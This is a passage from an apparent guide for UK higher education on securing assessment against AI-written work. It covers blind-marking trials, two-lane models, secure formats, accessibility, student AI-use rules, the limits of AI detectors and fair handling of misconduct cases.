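5. **Record the result.** Write down the model, date, instructions, time spent, each AI mark, the students' median and whether a marker raised a concern. Keep this record with the department's evidence for condition B4.
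6. **Rate the exposure.** Call it high if someone without subject knowledge got a pass, medium if the work passed only after a person who knew the subject had corrected it, and low if it failed even then. A marker's suspicion shouldn't lower the rating, because suspicion rarely proves anything.
7. **Repeat the test every year.** A task that AI failed last year needs a new test, because the models have improved. If AI passed and the task hasn't changed, the department can skip the test and keep the high rating.

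Blind marking needs permission and some money. At Reading the researchers consulted the pro vice-chancellor for education, the teaching deans and the head of school, and arranged paid cover for the extra marking. The university's ethics lead treated the project as quality assurance, so it did not need a research ethics application. At a session afterwards, markers heard what had happened, and the researchers found them supportive. A department with 15 students on a module can't hide five extra scripts, but it can mix them with last year's work and ask a colleague from elsewhere to mark the whole set.

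Letting AI do the marking would be cheaper, but it could make an assessment seem harder for AI to complete than it is. In the physics data, AI markers gave systematically lower marks to AI-written essays than to students' essays under almost all conditions, while human markers saw no difference. The department needs to know how its own markers would grade the work.

Five AI-written scripts are enough to reveal a serious problem. If AI could pass a task only half the time, all five would pass only about 3% of the time. A few failures are much weaker evidence that AI can't complete the task, because AI that passed 40% of the time would still fail three times in a row about one time in five. A student who cared about the result could also keep trying.

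A large programme may have a hundred or more tasks, but the department doesn't need to run a blind trial on every one. A lecturer can first read one AI answer to each task. If the answer plainly deserves a pass, the department can rate the task high without a trial. It can then run blind trials on the doubtful cases, starting with tasks that carry a lot of marks or provide the only evidence for a learning outcome.

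The ratings describe what students could do with AI, though most may not do it. In HEPI's 2026 survey, as the House of Lords Library reports, 12% of students said they had used AI-generated text directly, far fewer than had used AI in some way for assessed work. Using a method designed to draw out behaviour that people won't admit to directly, Newton (2025) estimated that 22% of the UK students in a survey had cheated in 2023/24. But a transcript doesn't show which students cheated, so if AI can complete a task, the marks are weaker evidence of what any student who took it can do.

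### How much of the mark is secure

Once a department has rated its tasks, it can work out how much of a degree depends on the exposed ones. In an invented example, a student takes six modules of equal size, each with an essay worth 60% and a supervised exam worth 40%. AI writes all six essays, and each scores 65, slightly below the average for AI's essays in the physics data. The student gets 35 in every exam, and the pass mark is 40.

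The mark for each module is 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 35 = 39 + 14 = 53. All six modules have the same mark, so the student passes the year with an average of 53, a lower second, despite failing every supervised test.

The programme looks well protected if someone counts exams, because there is one in every module and half of all the assessments are supervised. Adding more would not help by itself. If each module replaced its exam with two, each worth 20%, the student could fail twelve exams at 35 and still average 53. The result changes only when secure work carries more of the mark:

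| Share of mark from supervised exams | This student's average | Exam mark needed to reach 40 overall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59 | 0 |
| 40% | 53 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 47 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 41 | 33.8 |
| 100% | 35 | 40 |

At the original weighting, the essays contribute 39 marks, so the student needs only 2.5 out of 100 in the exams to pass. If the weights are reversed, with 60% on the exams, the student still passes with 47. The student would fail on the average alone only if the exams counted for more than five-sixths of the mark.

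Some universities already require students to pass each component separately, and under that rule this student would fail at any of these weightings. Where marks are averaged across components, a programme team should add up the share of the final award that comes from tasks with a low rating or proper supervision, then do the same for each learning outcome. A degree could have 80% of its marks in supervised exams and still provide no secure evidence that a graduate can plan an investigation, if the only task that tests this is a take-home project.

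## Choosing between supervised assessment and assessment that allows AI

When AI can complete a task that counts towards a degree, a department can secure the task or open it. A secure assessment takes place under conditions that prevent unauthorised help, including from AI. An open assessment assumes that students will use AI. Many departments have tried a compromise in which students work at home and promise not to use AI. Departments can't enforce that promise, and students who keep it may get lower marks than those who don't.

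The choice depends on what the task has to show. A nurse must be able to notice, without asking a chatbot, that a drug dose is ten times too high, so somebody has to watch student nurses calculate doses. A town planner will probably write reports with AI at work, so a planning student can reasonably do the same at university. But the planner also needs to know enough about flood risk to spot a bad paragraph, and a good report written with AI doesn't prove that. Many learning outcomes combine both kinds of skill, so they need a task that allows AI and some supervised check of the knowledge behind it.

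A secure assessment can include AI. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* gives the example of an architecture student who uses an image generator in a supervised mock client meeting. The examiner can see what the student does with the tool, which is impossible if the student works at home.

### The two-lane model at Bath

The University of Sydney devised the model that the University of Bath now uses. Sydney's lane 1 consists of supervised, in-person assessments that check whether students have met the outcomes of their degree. Lane 2 covers everything else, and students can use whatever tools help them learn. *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment*, an article about Sydney's decision to make the model official policy, distinguishes "discursive" changes, which tell students what they may do, from "structural" changes to the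 assessment itself. The two lanes are a structural change. In New Zealand, the University of Auckland's Senate endorsed the model in November 2025, according to *Two Lanes, One Question* by AUSA, the students' association.

Bath arrived at this choice after using a discursive system, one that relies on instructions to students. Fern and Mason, two of its staff, explained in a presentation that the university began working on AI in assessment in November 2022 and that this work included an audit of existing assessments. In 2024/25 it adopted a "traffic light" scheme in which category A banned AI, B allowed it for specific purposes and C made it an essential part of the task. The weak point was coursework in category A, because nothing stopped students from using AI.

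The University of Bath, in *The Two-Lane Approach to GenAI Assessment Categorisation* (2023), a page it has updated since, sums up the change as "'Don't use' becomes 'can't use' (as far as possible)". The new lanes replaced the categories in September 2026. Some typical tasks moved as follows:

| Task | Old category | Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Invigilated exam without AI | A | Closed |
| Essay written at home, AI banned | A | Open |
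| Report with AI allowed for planning | B | Open |
| Project that requires AI | C | Open |

Bath applies a strict test for the closed lane. *Teaching and assessing in the Two-Lane framework* (University of Bath, 2026) classes an exam as open if students could feasibly reach an AI tool during it, and classes all written or recorded coursework as open. For 2026/27, lecturers had to tell students which lane each assessment was in, and directors of teaching had to update the map of assessments for each course. Larger changes will take longer, because switching from an essay to an exam needs internal approval and consumer law restricts what a university can change partway through a year. Redesign also takes staff time. *Learning in the Open Lane* (Fern, 2026) describes a workshop at which 14 academics spent two days on it.

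Fleming and Harrison-Graves wrote in November that the model had already made Bath's assessments more resilient. Bath had not yet finished its first semester under the full system, and its staff guidance, updated on 27 November, gives no results. Some course teams may have redesigned tasks during the preceding transition year. But relabelling a home-written essay as open adds no secure evidence to a degree. Relabelling helps because the course map now shows which outcomes have no secure evidence, so the team can address them. Bath's guidance sets no minimum share of closed-lane marks, so the result will depend on what each team does with its map.

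### Secure formats and how students can defeat them

The OfS and Advance HE refer to the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments. The university's *Secure assessment* requires high confidence that students followed the rules and a way to verify that they did the task themselves. The five types it recognises are observed exams and tests, interactive orals, performances, observed placements and supervised projects. Almost all rely on somebody watching the student, preferably in person.

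A closed-book exam is good at testing what students can recall, calculate and work out alone. Everyone answers the same questions under the same conditions, so the marks are easy to compare. An exam is a poor test of research, redrafting or anything else that takes more than a few hours. Students can cheat by using a hidden phone, an earpiece or smart glasses, by getting the questions early or by sending someone else. In *Program level assessment design and the two-lane approach* (2024), the University of Sydney expected exam halls to become harder to secure as manufacturers build AI into glasses and earpieces.

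In an invigilated computer exam with the internet blocked, students can also write code, analyse data or edit their prose properly. The time limit still favours fast readers and typists. Security depends on the software as well as the invigilators, because a student might use a remote connection or find an AI assistant still switched on in the spreadsheet. University machines are safer than students' own laptops because IT staff can check them beforehand.

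In a viva, an examiner questions a student in person, often about work the student has submitted. The University of Melbourne's *Interactive oral assessment (IOA)* describes a version that tests understanding, reasoning, the application of concepts and communication. An examiner can ask why a student left three patients out of an analysis, then follow up the answer. But a fifteen-minute viva covers little of a syllabus, and examiners may ask questions of different difficulty. Students examined early can tell later ones what they were asked, so the department needs a large bank of comparable questions. Rehearsing with a chatbot is less of a concern, since a student who can then handle unexpected follow-up questions has learned something. Vivas by video call are much less secure because software can put answers on the student's screen, and Sydney treats them as open assessments.

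Presentations test how well a student explains something to an audience, but a student can read out a script that AI wrote. Melbourne lists project presentations among its interactive orals, in which students discuss their work with staff. Sydney classed presentations as probably insecure when it counted its assessments. The discussion makes the difference, because a presentation without questions is little more secure than an essay. In a group presentation, each member needs to answer some questions alone, or one well-prepared student can answer for the rest.

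Practical exams show whether students can take blood, wire a circuit or identify a rock. Medical schools often send students round a series of timed stations, with an examiner at each. This takes a lot of staff and equipment and samples only a few skills. Students who find out what the stations are can also memorise a routine without understanding it. A laboratory report written at home is open work, even if staff closely supervised the experiment.

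A live performance is direct evidence of technique and interpretation in music or drama. AI may suggest how to phrase a passage, but the student still has to play it. Performance is a weak test of what the student knows about the piece and its history. A recording is less secure because the student can edit it or generate parts of it with AI.

Melbourne's other two types depend heavily on the supervisor. A placement supervisor sees far more of a student than an examiner does, but may be lenient with someone likeable, and standards differ between workplaces. For projects, Melbourne expects "sustained, structured supervision" with checks along the way. A supervisor who only receives drafts by email can't tell who wrote them. Sydney classed its dissertations and honours theses as insecure, and many English dissertations would probably count as insecure too.

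### What to mark when students use AI

An open task isn't valid if AI can do the part that earns the marks. For example, a current model can supply everything needed for a report that gives 30% of its marks for structure and style, 30% for summarising the literature and 40% for argument. Disguising the question won't help much. Bath suggests fictional scenarios as a short-term measure to stop students typing the question directly into an AI tool, but students can paste in the whole scenario.

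Bath's better advice is to set tasks that need judgement, synthesis, critique and careful use of sources. Sydney recommends criteria based on application, analysis, evaluation and creation. These are sensible things to teach, but AI can also write a decent critique, so the department has to find out how much of the judgement was the student's.

One popular answer is to mark the process. A pro vice-chancellor at Bristol argued for this in Times Higher Education's *'Focus on process, not end product' in AI-era assessments* (2026), so that students learn from their mistakes instead of producing flawless work polished by AI. Times Higher Education's *Assessing students' academic writing when AI can produce a first draft* (2026) advises lecturers to ask students to show more of how they wrote and made decisions. Bath looks for "windows" on learning, such as drafts, laboratory records, seminar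 contributions and saved stages of a computer program. It also asks staff where errors and false starts could count as evidence.

This is good teaching, but much of the evidence is easy to fake. A student can ask AI for a clumsy first draft, two rounds of revision and a log explaining each change. A plan that a lecturer saw the student write in class is much better evidence than a folder of drafts uploaded at the end.

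A stronger design adds a short supervised stage. In an invented example, planning students write a report advising a council on whether to allow 80 houses beside a river, and may use any AI tool. They also submit a page listing the report's most important claims, how they checked each one and what they changed as a result. A week later, in a supervised room without AI, each student gets their own report and a revised flood map, and has 45 minutes to explain which of their recommendations no longer hold. The report counts for 40% of the mark and the supervised response for 60%.

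Students remain responsible for everything in the report, so they lose marks for an invented source even if AI invented it. The supervised stage tests whether they understand what they submitted, and a student who never read the report will have little to say about the map. Students could still prepare by asking AI what might change, so the lecturer should choose a change they can't easily predict. Melbourne doesn't yet count combinations like this as secure and says they need further work. A cautious department would give the supervised part its own pass mark.

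Bath also suggests spot-check vivas, annotated scripts or reflective commentaries as an extra safeguard. It warns that these suit small groups and can create new barriers for students already at a disadvantage. Spot-checking one student in ten may deter some cheating, but it gives the department no direct evidence about the other nine.

Open tasks can still carry marks. Sydney points out that marks make students put in effort, and it has considered marking open tasks as pass or fail, which would reduce the advantage of a student who pays for a better model. Bath gives every student access to Microsoft Copilot to reduce the same advantage, although students can still buy something stronger. If a task requires AI, Bath asks staff to prepare for students who object on religious, ethical or political grounds and to consider another way for them to meet the learning outcome.

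### Placing secure assessments across a degree

In Sydney's 2024 count, only about 14.5% of marks came from types of assessment that the university thought likely to be secure, with another 18% unclear. Assignments carried 40.8% of the marks, supervised exams 12.5% and oral exams 0.2%. Sydney did not think the low total was necessarily a problem, because securing everything would be "untenable" for staff and students and would crowd out work that helps people learn. It was more concerned that, without planning across each degree, the secure assessments might miss what the degree was supposed to certify.

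Planning therefore starts with the outcomes of the whole degree. The Australian Catholic University's *What are secure assessments?* advises course leaders to test each outcome through several different supervised tasks, but not to secure every module. Sydney suggests ending each year with a "hurdle", a secure task that students must pass whatever their other marks. The hurdles could progress from an oral discussion to a final exam.

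The University of Melbourne has a simpler rule, described in *Assuring learning at Melbourne*: at least half the marks in each subject must come from secure assessment, unless the university approves a secure design for the whole degree. This is easy to check, but an AI-written essay can still make up for a failed exam, because 65 on the essay and 35 on the exam average 50. The rule should also require students to pass the secure assessment.

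For a history degree, the plan might look like this:

- **Year 1:** a supervised analysis of unseen sources, in a module that everyone takes.
- **Year 2:** a research proposal written with any tools, followed by a viva on the choice of sources and method.
- **Year 3:** a dissertation with regular supervision and a must-pass viva, plus one supervised exam.

Optional modules could then keep long essays and open projects. The must-pass tasks have to be in compulsory modules, or students could avoid them by choosing different options.

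Hurdles also make a single bad day matter more. Suppose a student's usual mark is 43, the pass mark is 40, and the student's marks vary from day to day with a standard deviation of five. The student would fail about 27% of the time despite being good enough to pass. With one resit, the chance of failing both attempts falls to about 7%, assuming the two results are independent. Sydney recommends practice, multiple attempts and adjustments for this kind of assessment, and a department should have these in place before it introduces a hurdle.

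Fewer, better-placed assessments may also free up some of the resources needed for the extra supervision. Sydney cites research at Brunel University, where planning across whole programmes cut the burden of summative assessment by two-thirds.

### Staff time for 200 students

A department is choosing how to assess a hypothetical module of 200 students. The options are a 15-minute viva with two examiners, a two-hour exam with five invigilators, and coursework. Each exam script takes 20 minutes to mark, and each piece of coursework takes 30.

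| Format | Examining or invigilating | Marking | Total staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viva | 200 × ¼ hour × 2 = 100 | Within the slot | 100 |
| Exam | 5 × 2 hours = 10 | 200 × ⅓ hour = 67 | 77 |
| Coursework | 0 | 200 × ½ hour = 100 | 100 |

The vivas take no more staff time than the coursework, even for a large group, if the examiners finish marking within the slot. *Secure Assessment Type*, from the University of Newcastle in Australia, describes 15-minute vivas that included marking and wrap-up, so the conversation itself must have been shorter. If the two examiners needed five more minutes per student, the total would rise to 133 hours.

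A single examiner would need only 50 hours. Newcastle made audio recordings, with students' permission, so that staff could review the work if a student challenged a mark. If a colleague listened to 20 of the recordings, the total would be 55 hours, still less than for the exam. However, the risk of inconsistent marks would be greater because only one examiner would hear most students.

Timetabling the exams may be harder than finding the hours for them. One pair of examiners working five hours a day would need ten days, long enough for the questions to leak. Five pairs could finish in two days but would need to agree on standards first. The University of Melbourne's *Implementing Interactive Oral Assessments*, a guide based on a pilot in the university's arts faculty, covers scheduling, bookings and workload and includes six case studies.

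Replacing the coursework with an exam appears to save 23 hours, but students would lose the comments on their essays. If staff kept the essay as formative work and spent ten minutes commenting on each one, the comments would take 33 hours. The exam and comments together would take 110 hours, ten more than the coursework alone. Marking the coursework in full and adding a viva for every student would take 200 hours.

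These totals exclude writing questions, moderation, room hire and resits. The ten hours of invigilation may cost less than academics' time if the university employs invigilators by the hour. These costs are significant for universities that are already short of money. McVitty thinks institutions will have to invest more in their academics' skill at designing courses and assessments, and that those that did not recruit for these skills now have more to do.

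### Making secure assessment accessible

A strict time limit can harm students who read or write slowly because of dyslexia, students with pain or fatigue, and those whose condition varies from day to day. Students working in a second language also lose time. Someone with severe anxiety may know the material and still do badly in an exam hall. *What does it actually mean to secure an assessment?*, published by HERDSA, an Australasian society for higher education research, identifies surveillance and time limits as the security measures with the greatest potential to harm equity and trust. It adds that a badly designed time limit can give students more reason to cheat.

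*In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that viva examiners who mark fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer. Deaf students, some autistic students and people with social anxiety may also struggle with rapid questions from strangers. Examiners can see and hear the candidate, so vivas lack the protection against bias that anonymous marking gives.

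Departments can avoid some of this harm without individual adjustments. If a question needs 40 minutes, they can allow everyone an hour. Examiners can leave pace, hesitation and eye contact out of the marking criteria unless the course is meant to teach public speaking. They can also show candidates the format and sample questions beforehand, and let everyone pause or ask to see a question in writing.

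Other students will still need individual arrangements. In an exam, these might be extra time, rest breaks, a computer, a reader, a scribe or a smaller room. In a viva, a student might type answers, use a sign language interpreter, bring a supporter or meet the examiner beforehand. Some students need a different format, such as a supervised written response to the same questions. In the 200-student module, giving 30 students 25% extra time in a separate room would require only one more invigilator, for two and a half hours.

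Assistive technology is more difficult. A student may rely on speech recognition or a hearing aid that now contains AI, and a blanket ban on such tools would exclude that student from the exam. The department needs to agree beforehand which functions the student may use, and test them. *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, from the University of Sydney, classifies assessments partly by how adjustments apply to them, which encourages staff to think about adjustments before a student has to ask for one.

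The Equality Act 2010 requires institutions to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students and to anticipate what those students will need. Institutions don't have to lower the standard of competence, but they usually have to adjust how they test it. The courts applied that distinction in the case of Natasha Abrahart, a physics student at the University of Bristol who had severe social anxiety and died by suicide in 2018, on the day of a group presentation. A county court found in 2022 that the university had failed to make reasonable adjustments to oral assessments, and the High Court upheld the decision in 2024. A department that moves from essays to vivas therefore needs to know whether speaking is part of what it is testing or only a convenient way to test something else.

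Research on attainment gaps does not settle which format is fairest. John Richardson's 2015 review, *Coursework versus examinations in end-of-module assessment*, found that students tended to get higher marks when coursework was included, and that the difference was similar for men and women and across ethnic groups. However, Sehoya Cotner and Cissy Ballen's 2017 study of nine large introductory courses, *Can mixed assessment methods make biology classes more equitable?*, found that women did worse than men in exams but not in other kinds of assessment, and that the gap in overall marks narrowed when courses gave exams less weight. Neither study shows how a switch to vivas would affect disabled students.

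Departments should therefore compare results by group before and after a change, although one module provides only weak evidence. With 30 disabled students among 200, and marks with a standard deviation of 12, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four marks. Combining several modules or years would make the comparison more reliable. Old coursework marks may also partly reflect how much help each group got from AI, which complicates the comparison.

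*The off-ramp*, a blog post critical of the two-lane approach, argues that the approach will roll back inclusive education because only secure tasks will count as proof of learning. This is a real danger if "secure" comes to mean a timed exam. But leaving coursework insecure also harms students, including disabled students who did their own work and whose degrees employers may trust less. It is better to offer more than one secure format across a degree, so that no student has to prove everything in the format that suits them worst.

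### The dispute over exams in November 2026

Much of the argument in November was about what the OfS had said. The Guardian reported that the regulator wanted traditional exams back, while Times Higher Education reported only that it had urged universities to "consider returning" to in-person and closed-book exams. The summary by the OfS and Advance HE says that secure approaches "will often be the most effective", and that innovative assessments which integrate AI "will often be positive" if careful design protects their validity and reliability.

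The OfS prefers secure assessment for many purposes, as the press reported. But the press wrongly equated this with traditional exams, since Fleming and Harrison-Graves also mention presentations, performances and practical assessments. A university that responded by putting every student in an exam hall would be following the press's narrower version of the regulator's advice.

Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called a push for in-person assessment the "worst thing" that universities could do about AI, on the grounds that "going analogue" tests students' skills poorly, Times Higher Education reported. That is a good argument against handwritten exams in subjects where graduates will work with AI, or where the main skill is carrying out a long piece of research. But it is a much weaker argument against in-person assessment in general, which can involve a computer,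 a patient, a client or even AI. Leaving assessment as it is would also be worse in at least one respect, because a mark for unsupervised work that AI can complete is very little evidence of what the student can do.

Rust imagined academics cheering at having no more coursework to mark, and told them they had misread the report. Rust's own reading is mostly right, since the Melbourne list that the report cites includes practical options as well as closed-book exams. But the OfS is more cautious about open assessment than Rust suggests. Rust quotes it as advocating innovative assessment that integrates AI, and leaves out the warning about careful design in the second half of the same sentence.

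Rust's defence of coursework for learning is the strongest argument in the dispute, and the OfS's wording doesn't contradict it. But it is hard to keep students interested in essays that carry few marks. A department could require students to submit a draft before they sit the exam, or base part of the exam on the draft, so that those who did the work themselves have an advantage. Harriet Dunbar-Morris, provost of the University of Buckingham, had already predicted a mixture of this kind in May. In *AI, assessment and belonging*, she criticised the sector's reliance on traditional formats but expected that offering both AI-free and AI-supported assessment would become normal, because students need to learn to think without AI as well as to use it.

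## Writing rules on AI use and handling suspected breaches

The OfS and Advance HE found that students are often unsure what AI use their institution allows, and that the institution usually can't prove whether they followed its rules. Better-worded rules can clear up much of the confusion, but they do little to help prove a breach, so a department also needs a fair way to handle suspicions.

The QAA notes that 81% of students told HEPI in 2026 that their institution had a clear policy on AI in assessed work, up from 63% in 2024. Yet students in the QAA's focus groups were confused about what they could do. They had to work out both what the rules allowed and what the person marking their work would accept. One member of staff described students getting into trouble on one module for something that another module on the same programme allowed.

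Independent Higher Education, which represents independent institutions, heard similar complaints when its student advisory board ran a focus group. According to its *AI Project Report* (2026), some students had to declare their AI use without knowing how it would affect their marks. Others said they had detailed guidance with examples and felt more confident about what was expected. The group was too small to show how common either experience is.

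### What 96 policies asked of students

Illingworth (2026), in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, looked for AI policies at all 163 UK institutions with degree-awarding powers. The search, on 16 February 2026, covered only material available without a login and found 96 policies. Some of the other 67 institutions may have had one on an intranet.

Illingworth first counted words from two lists, one of 34 terms associated with detection, such as "misconduct" and "penalty", and one of 43 terms associated with education, such as "critical thinking". By this measure, 83 of the 96 policies (86%) were mainly educational, nine were balanced and four were mainly about detection.

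Illingworth then chose 19 policies to cover different types of institution and a wide range of scores, read them in full, and tagged each paragraph using 31 codes. One code recorded whether a policy distinguished AI use from misconduct. Only five of the 19 policies were genuinely educational. Eight focused on detection, four used educational language to describe compliance work, and two were balanced.

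Loughborough University's policy shows how the word count could mislead. Almost two-thirds of its matched words were educational, but the university told students to save AI's output, write an acknowledgement, describe what they had done and reference the tool. Illingworth saw this as a way to keep evidence for misconduct investigations. Six of the seven policies that institutions had placed mainly within their misconduct rules were detection-oriented. The exception was Durham University's, which is more than 9,000 words long and does not apply the misconduct process to AI use that is merely "unwise or unethical".

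Illingworth made every judgement alone, and the 19 policies were deliberately chosen to vary, so they can't be used to estimate a percentage for the sector. The view that saving drafts amounts to surveillance is also debatable, since drafts may be an honest student's best evidence. But the study does show that a supportive tone isn't enough to make a policy helpful. A supportive tone doesn't make a policy enforceable either. Canterbury Christ Church University, one of four that Illingworth praises, calls its approach "educative, rather than punitive" and still bans AI in assessed work.

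### Bans, scales and rules for each task

A ban on AI is the easiest rule to write, but students may not know what it covers. A member of staff told the QAA that disability advisers encourage dyslexic students to use Grammarly, which began as a writing checker and can now also write text. Those students worry about whether they are allowed to use it and what they have to declare.

Traffic lights and graded scales give lecturers a common vocabulary and let them set different rules for different tasks. The University of East Anglia sorts uses of AI into green and red, while the University of Stirling has five levels, from prohibition to creative integration. But one label has to cover many activities. Wonkhe identified at least six ways in which students use AI, and found that students often switch between them during a single assignment. A student who knows that an essay is "amber" may still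 not know whether they are allowed to use AI to reword a clumsy paragraph.

Advance HE, discussing HEPI's 2026 survey, highlighted the survey's suggestion that policies should be "clearer, accessible and assessment-specific". However, if every lecturer writes rules from scratch, students will face the inconsistency they already complain about. An institution can reduce this by defining its terms centrally and giving lecturers a template in which they fill in only the permitted uses. The programme leader can then compare all the rules before term starts.

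Like Bath's old ban on AI in coursework, none of these rules can stop students from misusing AI in unsupervised tasks. A lecturer can't see whether AI commented on a student's plan, as the rule allowed, or wrote the essay. Unclear rules can also lower students' grades. Wonkhe found that this had happened to some students who avoided tools they couldn't confirm were allowed.

Students told Wonkhe that they used AI differently when they expected to explain their work in person. They tested themselves and checked their reasoning instead of working on autopilot. These are students' own accounts, but they suggest that a short supervised task will influence behaviour more than additional written instructions.

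### Why honest students avoid declarations

Many institutions require students to declare how they used AI. The QAA's reviewers found these declarations almost routine at institutions that had engaged with the issue.

Suppose one student used AI to improve an essay's structure, which was allowed, and another had AI write the whole essay, which was not. The honest student gains nothing by declaring AI use on the cover sheet form and risks a lower mark from a lecturer who dislikes AI. The other student leaves the form blank because filling it in would mean confessing to misconduct. The marker then sees AI use declared only on the honest student's essay, and may wrongly trust the other one more.

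The QAA heard that students were reluctant to declare even legitimate use. Wonkhe concluded that declarations penalise honest students while catching "none of the heavy users". A survey and focus groups cannot establish that much, since nobody knows who all the heavy users are, but students do have an incentive to hide their use. Not declaring can also be risky, because the University of Liverpool's policy, which Illingworth quotes, warns that a student who refuses "may be attempting to hide the fact that the work is not their own".

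Some students in IHE's focus group welcomed declarations, which required them to explain their prompts and how far they had relied on AI. They felt that a transparent process helped them use it ethically. A department that wants honest answers should promise not to deduct marks for permitted use, and should keep the form from the marker until the mark is final. It should also drop any question whose answer nobody will use.

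### Rewriting a vague rule

Many students will have met a rule like this invented one:

> Students may use generative AI responsibly to support their learning, but must submit their own work and acknowledge AI appropriately.

A student can't tell from this whether translating a paragraph "supports learning", whether a sentence that AI has reworded is still their "own work", or whether a spelling check needs an acknowledgement. For a 2,000-word essay, the lecturer could write this instead:

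> - You may use AI to find and explain sources, criticise your plan or draft, and correct spelling and grammar. You don't need to declare any of this.
> - Don't submit sentences that AI wrote, reworded or translated. In Grammarly, you may accept corrections but not rewritten sentences.
> - Check every source yourself. You will lose marks for a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support your point, even if AI made the mistake.
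> - If your disability support plan allows other software, follow the plan.
> - Keep your notes and drafts until you have your final mark. They will help you if anyone questions your work.
> - In week 11 you will answer questions about your essay in a supervised class, without AI. Your answers count for 60% of the mark.
> - If you're unsure about anything, ask the module leader before you submit. We will post the answer for everyone.

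The lecturer still can't enforce the second instruction, so most of the marks come from the supervised class. A department that doesn't mind AI writing some of the essay could delete that instruction and keep the rest.

### How AI detectors work and where they fail

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* explains that Turnitin's detector, trained on samples of AI text and genuine academic writing, looks for highly predictable patterns. The percentage in its report is an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote, not the probability that the student cheated.

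A plagiarism report shows the source a student may have copied, so anyone can compare the two texts. An AI detector has no original to show, so if it highlights a paragraph, neither the student nor the panel can check whether it is right.

Paraphrasing can hide AI-generated text from detectors because it replaces predictable wording. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text* (2023), Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues ran AI text through a paraphrasing model. One detector caught 70.3% of the AI text before paraphrasing and 4.6% after, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of human writing. A detector may also correctly find signs of AI in an essay that broke no rule, if students are allowed to use AI to correct grammar.

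Detectors can also make more mistakes with people writing in a second language, who may use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of these essays as AI-written, but made few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren.

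Newer tests of AI detectors are more encouraging. Yang Jiang and colleagues, in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), built detectors for essays from an American graduate admissions test and found no bias against non-native speakers. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no mistakes on longer passages. But a detector trained for one exam may do worse on other writing, and Jabarian and Imas tested theirs on material such as reviews and news articles instead of student essays.

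In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) argues that AI detection is creating a fairness crisis for international students, and cites substantial research on detectors' unreliable results for non-native speakers. The 61% figure is too old to apply to current tools. But newer results don't show that every detector is reliable, so a university should check how its detector performs on its own students' writing. The QAA's participants pointed out that an accusation can also have more severe consequences for international students.

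### How many flags are false

Even a fairly accurate detector will wrongly flag some honest students' work. In an invented example, students submit 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI. The detector flags 80% of the AI-written essays and 2% of the other 800. It therefore catches 160 AI-written essays, misses 40, and wrongly flags 16 honest ones, so one in eleven of its 176 flags is false.

The proportion of false flags depends on how many students used AI and how well they hid it, as well as on the detector:

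| 1,000 essays | Guilty students flagged | Innocent students flagged | Guilty students missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote 200, detector catches 80% | 160 | 16 | 40 | 1 in 11 |
| AI wrote 50, detector catches 80% | 40 | 19 | 10 | About 1 in 3 |
| AI wrote 200, paraphrasing cuts the catch rate to 20% | 40 | 16 | 160 | 2 in 7 |

An average error rate can also hide unfairness. Suppose 200 of the 800 honest students write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 12 of them and four of the other 600. The overall error rate is still 2%, but the second-language writers receive three-quarters of the false accusations despite being only a quarter of the honest students.

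The risk also builds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of honest essays and each result were independent, an honest student who submitted 20 essays would have about a one in three chance of at least one false flag. In practice, a detector that reacts to writing style may flag the same students repeatedly and never flag others.

### Handling a suspected case

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which covers England and Wales, has published guidance and case summaries on AI. The OIA's *Casework note* on AI and its older, more general *Disciplinary procedures* support a process like this:

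1. **Record the suspicion.** The marker notes which parts of the work caused concern and why.
2. **Write to the student.** The letter states which rule the student may have broken and includes all the evidence, with any detector report and an academic's analysis of it. It gives reasonable notice of a meeting and says where to get advice, such as the students' union.
3. **Talk to the student.** Staff ask about the content of the work and how the student produced it, and invite the student to bring notes and drafts. They make any adjustments that a disabled student needs and keep a record.
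4. **Decide on all the evidence.** In a serious or disputed case, this is a job for a trained panel that comes to the matter afresh. It gives reasons for its finding and its penalty, and explains why a lighter penalty wouldn't do.
5. **Allow an appeal.** Someone with no earlier involvement considers it. Possible grounds include a procedural mistake, an unreasonable decision, new evidence, bias and a disproportionate penalty.

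If the appeal fails, the institution should send a Completion of Procedures Letter within 28 days, and the student then has 12 months to complain to the OIA. For minor or first offences, the OIA considers it good practice to educate students instead of punishing them.

An admission is strong evidence when the rule was clear. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) case summaries describe a student who told examiners in a viva that AI had helped to write their dissertation, but hadn't declared it on the form. The panel also considered draft notes and the student's written and spoken responses, and gave a mark of zero. The student complained that they got no credit for honesty. The OIA didn't uphold the complaint, because the policy was clear, the process was fair and the penalty was proportionate.

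A poor performance in a viva proves much less. In Wonkhe's survey, 38% of students admitted that they sometimes submitted work they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources, and AI use was not among the strongest predictors of this. Students also forget their work over time. In another OIA case, a university relied on a viva alone to decide that an international student hadn't written some coursework. It had shared none of its evidence beforehand, never asked how the student had worked, and didn't address the student's belief that Grammarly was allowed. The OIA upheld the student's complaint.

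An accurate record matters because a panel can misread an innocent answer. In a viva, one student mentioned looking up synonyms on Google, and explained that they did this because they were writing in a second language. The panel took the remark as an admission that AI had done some translating and paraphrasing for them. The OIA checked the full transcript and found no such admission. It also criticised the university for not looking at drafts or considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for a non-native speaker. The complaint succeeded only in part, because the university had reasonably found that the student had colluded.

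Invented references are a better clue to AI use than an unusual style, but they still need investigation. A postgraduate accused of using AI said that the false references were recording errors, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university didn't explain why it found this evidence unconvincing, and agreed to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns. A department can avoid some of this difficulty by marking the references as wrong, because it can prove they are wrong without knowing who or what produced them.

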